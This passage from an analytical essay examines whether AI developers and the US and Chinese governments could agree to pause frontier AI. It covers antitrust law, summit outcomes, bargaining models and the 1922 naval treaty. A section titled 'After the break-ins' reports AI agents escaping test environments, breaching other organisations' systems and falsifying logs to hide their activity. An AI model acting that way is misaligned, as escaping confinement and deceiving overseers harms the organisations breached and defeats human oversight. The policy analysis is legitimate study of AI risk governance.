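Sceptics see the safety warnings as advertising. Tech Trenches notes that the June essay appeared three days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and that each of the company's later statements came close to a product launch or a financing event. But AI companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any statement would come close to one. Anthropic also warned prospective investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. Such a warning can attract attention, but regulators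 and opposing lawyers can also quote it, so it is hard to explain as marketing alone.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, doesn't depend on what rivals do. The signatories say that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and commit themselves to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

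- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet to set safety standards. They promise to do all this "regardless of whether this is required", though they say it may make sense to put the steps into law. None of these commitments limits how fast they develop AI. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards the auditors apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out.

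Companies could sign without waiting for one another because the promises required little of them. Still, the heads of Meta and xAI, along with everyone else, accepted the principle of outside audits, which a pacing agreement would need. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could make a law less likely.

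### Why a binding deal between companies may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause might count as such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

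The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. The risk is high if the companies sign a joint contract. It is lower if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. To prove that the companies had an agreement, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause work.

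Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on outsiders, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. The Justice Department could not fully protect it, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue.

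Antitrust fears seem to affect what companies do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the labs and quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. But antitrust law doesn't explain why a company won't slow down alone, and a company that would rather not slow down can cite it as a respectable reason to refuse a joint pause.

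Congress could create an antitrust safe harbour for safety cooperation, perhaps modelled on the exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks, as Lawfare suggests. Regulators could also promise to weigh the benefits of such cooperation before condemning it. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring.

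### A law that binds American companies

Such a law would also remove the fear of domestic rivals. A company that slowed down would know that its American competitors had to do the same, that the government could penalize any that didn't, and that no company's refusal could void the arrangement. In June, Amodei supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In November, he set out five principles for legislation that would supply the trigger, auditor and deadline the June offer lacked. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, admit embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block training or deployment at capability thresholds if safeguards had not kept up.

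These principles are not yet a bill, and Amodei named no sponsor for the speed limit. Anthropic had earlier promoted a much weaker draft bill in Congress, which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, that draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules, whereas Amodei now says states should generally be free to go further. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for regulation, but Trump opposes broad restrictions.

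Critics argue that companies like Anthropic want regulation because it protects them from competition. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generics. Amodei replied that the laws Anthropic has supported are designed to slow the leaders. In a post reproduced by The Code, he noted that California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Responding to the same charge in August, he said the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026).

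He is right about that, but the same criticism can apply to his own proposals. Mandatory audits favour incumbents because they cost a rich company a smaller share of its budget. A cap on capability favours challengers, at least for a while, because they can catch up while the leaders wait. Exemptions protect small companies only until they approach the frontier, which is when they would begin to threaten the leaders. A limit that benefits incumbents may still reduce the danger, and incumbents would be more willing to accept it, though they would benefit at the expense of challengers and customers.

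American law cannot bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that a slowdown must not let China overtake. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period for every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, that delay would use up about 29% to 83% of a 6-to-12-month lead. The loss would be smaller if they depend partly on copying American models, because the delay would leave them less to copy.

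Amodei wants to protect the lead by slowing China down, with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against copying. Zvi supports three bills for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lifland doubts the lead can provide enough time, because making superintelligent AI safe would probably take many years of slower progress. Lifland would rather the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

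## Whether Washington and Beijing agree about the danger

The United States and China would find a slowdown much easier to negotiate if both governments believed that superintelligence would kill their own people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues on its companion site that this belief would be enough to make a government want to sign a ban and help enforce it, because it would have nothing to gain by rushing ahead. The site compares such a government to North Korea's, which broke international rules to build nuclear weapons but hasn't used them on its enemies because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war.

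The argument has four premises: building ASI would almost certainly be catastrophic, the catastrophe would hit the builder as well as everyone else, leaders can come to believe this, and leaders who believe it will act on it. If all four are true, an agreement easily meets both the participation and the compliance constraint. Almost any treaty is worth joining when the alternative is death, and a government that succeeded in cheating would kill itself along with everyone else.

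### How likely catastrophe has to be

The site concedes that the odds matter. It says some state might be reckless enough to build AI that had a 95% chance of making its creator rich and powerful and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many people who take extinction seriously give odds closer to those than to certainty. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes a September post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate of the risk if somebody builds ASI may be higher, since it's possible that nobody will build it within ten years. But it would have to be much higher to support the book's first premise.

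A treaty can be worth joining at much lower odds than the book gives, though. Suppose two equal countries are considering a treaty under which neither builds ASI. As in the earlier stag hunt, each values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40 and extinction at 0. Each values life under the treaty at 60, which is less than the 70 it would give an undominated world without one, because the treaty delays AI's benefits and lets foreign inspectors in. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, so a race that ends safely is worth 70 on average. One country puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other at 2%, whoever builds the ASI:

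| Chance of catastrophe | Both join the treaty | Both race | It races, rival stops | It stops, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| 2% | 60 | 68.6 | 98 | 39.2 |

The worried country prefers the treaty to a race by 25 points, while the unworried country prefers the race by 8.6, although both want the same things and are considering the same treaty. With these values, both would prefer the treaty if they put the risk above about 14%. A country that expected to win the race nine times in ten would prefer the treaty only if it put the risk above 36%.

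An agreement to stop requires both countries to be convinced of the danger. If only one is, the unworried country races whatever its rival does. The worried country knows this, so it has to choose between racing, which it values at 35, and stopping alone, which it values at 20. It races too, even though it believes the race has a 50% chance of causing extinction. It would stop alone only if it put that chance above about 71%, and its rival would then build ASI anyway.

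Concessions worth 8.6 would persuade the unworried country to join but not to comply, because racing secretly while its rival holds back is worth 98 to it.

### From understanding to policy

The premise that the danger falls on everyone holds for an ASI that escapes control and kills people everywhere, but it is much weaker for the dangers that governments currently spend most of their time on. A contributor to DigiChina's May 2026 forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, writes that Beijing worries American companies could build powerful cyber tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. If a government mainly fears its rival's AI, it has a reason to build its own.

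North Korea's leaders avoid nuclear war, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because they still wanted the bomb. A country can benefit from owning nuclear weapons without using them. The book argues that no country could benefit from ASI in this way, because building it is what kills everyone. A leader who hasn't accepted that point is likely to think of ASI as something like the bomb, terrible to use but worth having.

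The evidence from 2026 on whether leaders can be convinced of the danger is mixed. In September the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*, but neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump has heard the warnings and rejects them. In a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump took this as a sign of a hoax, so more warnings of the same kind may do little to persuade him. It is at least as reasonable to think that people who warn against their own product are more likely to mean it.

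The last premise, that being convinced of the danger determines policy, is the weakest of the four. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Senator Ted Cruz said in September that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Hubinger takes extinction seriously, yet works at a company that builds frontier AI. Neither position is irrational for someone who expects others to continue, as the worried country's choice shows. A convinced president would also need support at home. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks Trump has been less able to deliver what he promises China since his party lost Congress in November.

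The site's answer to an unconvinced leader is that a coalition of powers that fear AI could make racing too dangerous. That might work against a small country, but not against the United States or China.

### Washington's position

Trump set out his view in two posts on 14 September. In the first, which TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* prints in full, he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. In the second, he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a hoax.

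Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. According to the longer transcript in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he also said that "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would rein things in if they had to. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued similarly that the country must not fall behind but should keep the ability to intervene, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

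In June the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds, as RedState recounts. So it accepts that some models are dangerous in the wrong hands and that the government may restrict them, but not that the United States should advance more slowly. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the same argument against hurried safety legislation, saying the country would "lose the race to China".

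### Beijing's position

Chinese leaders talk about losing control much more readily. On 24 June Premier Li Qiang warned a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos*). On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should build early-warning and emergency-response systems and ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to the official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

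It is unclear how much of this concerns the danger the book describes. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, calls it Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. But she notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The best hint of a deeper worry is Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which suggests some concern about flaws in the models themselves. Arcesati doesn't think this or other signals from Beijing show that China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad.

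In the same speech, Xi called for faster innovation, more open-source AI and wider use of AI throughout the economy. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He was probably referring to American export controls, which he had earlier criticised in similar terms.

China's government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". This is Wang's summary, not an official statement, but the Foreign Ministry's response to Amodei is consistent with it. Amodei had called for keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to pace development. On 14 September, the day of Trump's posts, the ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt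 global AI governance.

Beijing's suspicion of Amodei's plan is reasonable, because he wants to preserve America's lead partly by slowing China down. But its rejection of that plan is weak evidence about how it would respond to equal limits. Beijing was replying to the head of an American company, and Washington had just dismissed the whole idea. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more direct reason for pessimism. Ng told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for engaging Chinese companies and the government, and suggested starting with shared cybersecurity practices and preventing terrorist misuse.

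### What the summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the Chinese government announced that the two sides had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House didn't confirm this at the time. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

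The September summit in Washington made the dialogue official. In the White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, the two countries establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up a channel for communicating about SI incidents. SI is Trump's new name for AI. The trade items are far more exact. China will import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, and the two sides recommend better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI items contain no quantities, and the only deadline is November, for the next exchange.

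Even the incident channel needs a lot of work before it can function. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. McGuire thinks China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

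The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, was about military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes more general Chinese wording, in which Xi urged the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent's version would extend an agreement from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that this was the first time China had said so.

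Competition over chips continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

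### Why a hotline is not a limit

These agreements are useful, but none of them restricts what either country may build. An incident channel lowers the risk that one government mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but both can use it while developing AI as fast as they can. A rule about human control of weapons restricts how armed forces use AI, but a country could follow it while training more capable systems. A limit on capability would require each government to give up something it wants now to reduce a danger that one of them publicly calls a hoax.

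So we can't infer much about a pause from both governments' agreement to a hotline. In the example, the worried country would want a hotline, and so would the country that puts the risk at 2% and refuses the treaty. The hotline is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since neither side has to change its plans much.

The better argument for these small agreements is that they could produce what a later limit would need. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, suggests common methods for evaluating models. With those, the two countries could agree on a threshold for offensive cyber capability, or on how developers should test the isolated environments where they run dangerous models. Reddy still doubts that cooperation will extend to limits on capability. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie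 Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security whatever the other does. That avoids the problem of trust, but it produces only the precautions that a country would want to take alone.

### What leaders say and what they believe

A government may hide how much it wants a deal, as in Myerson's bargaining example. With the numbers above, appearing unworried could win it concessions worth 8.6. A president who doubted the danger would write something like Trump's hoax post, but a frightened president might also write it before bargaining.

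In Trump's case, the simpler explanation is more likely.

Washington isn't negotiating over limits on AI, so a bluff couldn't win it better terms. Trump also took this position seven weeks before the midterm elections, when defending the industry was politically risky. The New Republic cites an August survey in which 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, though people can oppose those without fearing superintelligence. The hedges in the UN speech suggest that he doesn't put the risk at zero, but not that he puts it anywhere close to 14%.

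China's leaders may instead have reason to overstate their worry. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum that Beijing treated frontier model safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. As they catch up, China gains more by showing foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Xi had also warned about loss of control in January, at a study session for the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership. That is somewhat better evidence of what he believes, because he was addressing his own officials. However, the session covered future technologies in general, and outsiders see only summaries of such sessions.

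A government's actions would be more informative than its speeches if they required it to give something up and rivalry couldn't explain them. Few actions so far meet both conditions. Washington's block on foreign access to Anthropic's models kept them from rivals, so rivalry could explain it. Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to their country's most advanced models, but Arcesati points out that they may be worried about leaking know-how. Neither government has limited how fast its own developers may advance.

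### After the break-ins

The agent break-ins of 2026 gave both governments real-world evidence of the danger. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems, as Reddy recounts. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

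These incidents changed minds in the industry, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for proposing to pace development. They didn't visibly change either government's position on limiting capability, and both rejected such limits in September. But they may have changed what the two governments were willing to discuss. By September, the dialogue announced in May had gained an incident channel, which Triolo expects would likely be used if an agent broke into foreign systems. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that the break-ins led to the channel.

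Reddy blames the break-ins on poorly designed test environments, which let increasingly capable agents do things they weren't supposed to. This is a less frightening explanation than the book would give. A government that accepts it will want better test environments and faster warnings, and can get both without a pause. Even a government that became much more worried might not change its policy. In the example, if an incident raised the unworried country's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10%, the country would still value the race (63) above the treaty (60).

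## How a pause divides gains between the leader and the follower

Even if both governments were frightened enough to prefer a pause to a race, they could still end up racing. The terms of a pause affect which country will be ahead when development resumes, and each may hold out for terms the other won't accept.

### The bargaining range

The bargaining range is the set of terms that every party whose consent is needed prefers to having no deal. Suppose control of advanced AI is worth 100, which the leader and the follower can split however they agree. If they race instead, there is a 20% chance of ruin, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise the winner takes all 100, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning. The leader then expects 80% of 70, or 56, and the follower expects 80% of 30, or 24. Racing is worth 80 in total and an agreement is worth 100, which leaves a gain of 20 to share. Both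 therefore prefer any deal that gives the leader between 56 and 76.

The 20 to be shared is the value of avoiding ruin, so a lower risk leaves less to share. If the risk were 5%, only 5 would be left. Postponing AI's benefits also leaves less to share. If the delay reduced the value of an agreement from 100 to 90, the original 20 would fall to 10. Washington could widen the range of acceptable deals by making refusal worse for the follower, for instance through trade pressure on China.

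Optimism can eliminate the range of splits that both sides would accept. Suppose both agree that a race carries a 20% risk of ruin. If the leader believes it would win 80% of the races that don't end in ruin, it needs 64 of the 100 units to be shared under a pause. If the follower believes it would win 45% of them, it needs 36, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Their estimates add up to 125%, so at least one of them is wrong. With a 5% risk of ruin, the range would disappear once their estimates added up to about 105%. The smaller both sides think the danger is, the less they can disagree about who would win before the range disappears.

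The idea comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two sides who can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight over it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than that. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. Each side has private information that it may gain by misrepresenting, and states sometimes can't commit to keeping a deal. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

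### Why the countries can't just compare notes

Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information should make the same estimate of who would win a war. If they disagree, one of them knows something the other doesn't, or at least one is reasoning badly. A government with private information may be unable to share it convincingly, or may lose its advantage by sharing it.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Russia therefore saw little reason to compromise. Japan couldn't convince Russia by announcing that its forces were better than Russia thought, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining its war plan would have helped them defeat it. A country with a secret method for training better models would have the same difficulty, since the most convincing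 way to prove that the method works would be to reveal it.

Even a government that reasons perfectly may risk a race. Suppose a research result known only to the follower makes it either weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 45% chance, and the leader can make one final offer. An offer of 36 would satisfy the follower in either case and leave the leader with 64. An offer of 24 would leave the leader with 76 if the follower is weak, but a strong follower would refuse and race, which would be worth only 44 to the leader. The low offer is better for the leader if it thinks the follower is more than 62.5% likely to be weak. If it puts that chance at 75%, it will make the low offer and accept a 25% risk of a race that both countries would rather avoid. The follower can't prevent this by announcing a good result, because a weak follower would make the same announcement to get 36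 instead of 24.

### A prize that only one country can win

Only one country can be first to build superintelligence, so the prize may seem impossible to divide. Fearon doubts that indivisibility is the real obstacle to agreement in most disputes, because governments can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

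*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) points out that two states can draw lots even for something they can't divide. Suppose control is worth 100 to a winner that can build carefully. A draw that gave the leader a 70% chance of control would then be worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the follower, and both would do better than by racing. But the loser could restart the race instead of accepting the result. Powell therefore treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, in which a better deal exists but at least one side may have a reason to break it.

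### Promises that shifting power undermines

Commitment problems can prevent a deal even when the countries agree on all the facts. Fearon compares the situation to that of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that a country that secretly resumes work first during a pause raises its chance of winning to 80% if it is the leader, or 45% if it is the follower. Breaking out in this way is then worth 64 to the leader or 36 to the follower, so no division of 100 gives both countries more than they could get by breaking out. These figures match those in the case of rival optimism, but here neither country is mistaken, because each figure applies to the race that country would start.

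A pause can also shift the balance of power even if nobody cheats. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is 20 in the example. Suppose the countries pause now and leave the division of control until later. The follower uses the time to overtake the leader, and its chance of winning a later race rises from 30% to 60%. It would then accept no less than the 48 it could expect from racing, so the most it can credibly promise the leader today is 52. The leader expects 56 from racing now, so it races. Both would have been better off if the follower could have committed to giving the leader 60.

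With these numbers, the leader will refuse a pause that raises the follower's chance above 55%. The follower will refuse one that lets the leader pull so far ahead that the follower's chance falls below 5%.

In Fearon's analysis, a country in relative decline can behave this way even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. This fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

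The country that is gaining can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own growth. For example, a follower might accept a cap on its computing power because the leader would refuse to pause without one. It could also make concessions to the leader before the pause begins. If these were worth 5, the leader could count on 57 instead of 52 and would join.

### What a freeze locks in, and how it ends

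The two obvious ways to freeze capability each favour one side. If every developer stops where it is, the leader keeps its lead in trained models, but if everyone may build up to the leader's current level, the follower catches up while the leader waits. This is why Friedman's question about who would keep the technological lead is hard to avoid. A freeze on training may also leave countries free to build chip factories and power stations, or to copy each other's methods, so the lead could change even if nobody trained a better model.

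The restart matters as much as the pause, because a pause that ends in the same race merely postpones it. With the same 20% risk and the same odds, the countries would still expect 56 and 24, only later. Suppose instead that safety research during the pause cuts the risk to 5%, and the countries then race without having agreed on a division:

| Follower's chance of winning at the restart | Leader expects | Follower expects |
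|---|---|---|
| 30% (lead preserved) | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| 40% (lead narrowed) | 57 | 38 |
| 50% (lead gone) | 47.5 | 47.5 |

The leader needs 56, so it can tolerate the follower catching up only until the follower's chance reaches about 41%. It could tolerate more catching up if the countries negotiated how to divide the gains at the restart, because they would avoid the remaining risk and the follower could compensate the leader for its smaller lead.

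Seemingly technical clauses about how development restarts can decide whether a country joins a pause. A right to resume at short notice favours whoever has kept more chips and researchers ready. If both governments must agree that it is safe to resume, the country that is falling behind can refuse until it has caught up.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 three naval rivals, the United States, Britain and Japan, accepted unequal limits on their fleets. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had opened the Washington conference by proposing that countries stop building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the centre of each fleet, for ten years and scrap those under construction. The US, British and Japanese fleets would be kept in the ratio 10:10:6. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets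 the eventual limits at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

The countries disagreed about how strong they already were. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Japanese delegation put the existing ratio of British, American and Japanese strength at 147:100:70.5. Although that estimate put Britain well ahead, Britain accepted equality with the United States because it expected to come third if the race continued.

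Japan was harder to satisfy. Its navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners broadly agreed, so they wanted to hold Japan to 60%. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the lower figure in exchange for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Without bases there, an American fleet crossing the ocean would be weaker. Hughes gave up little by agreeing to the ban, since he believed Congress wouldn't pay for major bases there anyway, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains. Kato also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

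American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's cables. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) says this helped the negotiators get Japan to accept its minimum position, though some translations arrived late and repeated what the press had already reported. In the example, a leader that knew the follower would settle for just over 24 could keep almost all of the 20. Governments negotiating over AI would have the same reason to spy on each other.

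The bargain became harder to maintain when the powers extended it to smaller warships in London in 1930. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a compromise limited Japan in the long term to little more than 60% of U.S. heavy cruiser tonnage, but the United States would finish its cruisers slowly enough that Japan would have about 72% in 1935. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi supported the deal because he thought Japan couldn't win an arms race. He was fatally shot soon after securing approval for it, and its opponents gradually drove its supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

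The Washington treaty ran until the end of 1936, and any member could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty at the earliest possible date. Its ambassador to Washington, Saito, asked for the "discontinuance of the ratio system" in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. According to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, the Foreign Office in Tokyo argued that unequal limits no longer protected Japan because ships and aircraft had advanced, and it proposed one upper limit for everyone. Hull (1934) acknowledged on behalf of the United States that any nation could decline to renew a treaty, in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. Japan's delegates walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936.

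Changes in what governments wanted explain this ending better than Powell's shifting-power mechanism does. In the early 1920s they had hoped to save money on warships, but by the mid-1930s they saw that building them could help revive their economies. The ratio had also become a measure of national status, so Japan demanded equality, and the United States and Britain refused. Powell's mechanism fits poorly because Japan wasn't clearly overtaking its rivals, and American and British leaders were confident that they would win a new arms race.

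The naval treaty let a member call a conference if changing circumstances affected its security, but any amendment needed mutual agreement. An AI treaty with fixed shares of computing power could be just as hard to amend, and might need revising much sooner because AI capabilities change faster than fleets. Still, the naval limits lasted more than a decade, which suggests that rivals can accept unequal terms for a while if the weaker side receives something it values in return.

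### Whether a leader can bind itself

A follower that accepts a smaller share also has to believe that the leader won't take the rest later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They want to make a rival less likely to attack before the United States gets such AI, and they treat restraint in using it as an alternative to not building it. But a follower would want similar assurances before agreeing to a pause that preserved the leader's lead.

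Suppose the countries agree that the leader gets 66 and the follower gets 34, and the leader later becomes powerful enough to take everything. In one of Patell and Guest's models, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if breaking the promise would make it lose at least as much as it gains. Here it would gain the follower's 34. If it would lose only 20, the largest share it can credibly promise the follower is 20, and a follower that expects 24 from racing would refuse the deal.

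A sacrifice by the leader doesn't reassure the follower if the leader loses just as much whatever it does later. An aggressive leader would make the same sacrifice, because it has even more to gain from preventing an attack until it is dominant. Reputation is also a weak safeguard. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries might no longer be able to. A future president may also want different things, and a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country made rich by AI.

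Patell and Guest therefore consider deposits that the United States would lose if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a violation. The United States might try to take them back by force, but doing that while also attacking its rival would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

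Other proposals would limit what the leader could do. Weapons could be built to fire only in response to an attack, or AI systems could be built to refuse to help threaten another country's survival. Rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret systems without these restrictions, and that the restricted systems wouldn't help build unrestricted successors. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee either. A trigger that automatically disabled American military data centres after a first strike would also have to resist false alarms and deliberate deception.

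Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the most drastic of these measures today. They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure what the United States will be able or want to do. In the example, the follower would accept 34 without any deposit if it put the chance of the leader taking it all back below about 29%. Giving Congress more control over first strikes, or writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, might bring the follower's estimate below that level. These measures would be less reassuring as the leader approached superintelligence and the follower became surer that the leader could take everything.

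### Pausing early or late

The balance of power may be easier to manage if countries pause early. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues against waiting until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people. By then AI would be so profitable that companies would lobby much harder against stopping. A few people with a good model might also be able to do research that once took a large team, which would make secret work harder to catch. Supporters of waiting reply that AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level AI could help with safety research. Dickens expects it to help capability research more, because capability progress is easier to measure.

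The main difficulty with an early pause is that fewer people are convinced of the danger early on. If both governments in the example put the risk of ruin at 2%, they have a gain of only 2 to share. The leader would then refuse a pause that raised the follower's chance of winning by more than about two percentage points. At a 20% risk, the leader would accept a rise of up to 25 points. At 50%, it would join even if the follower were certain to win any later race. Dickens accepts part of this argument, since job losses might anger the public enough to make a later pause politically easier.

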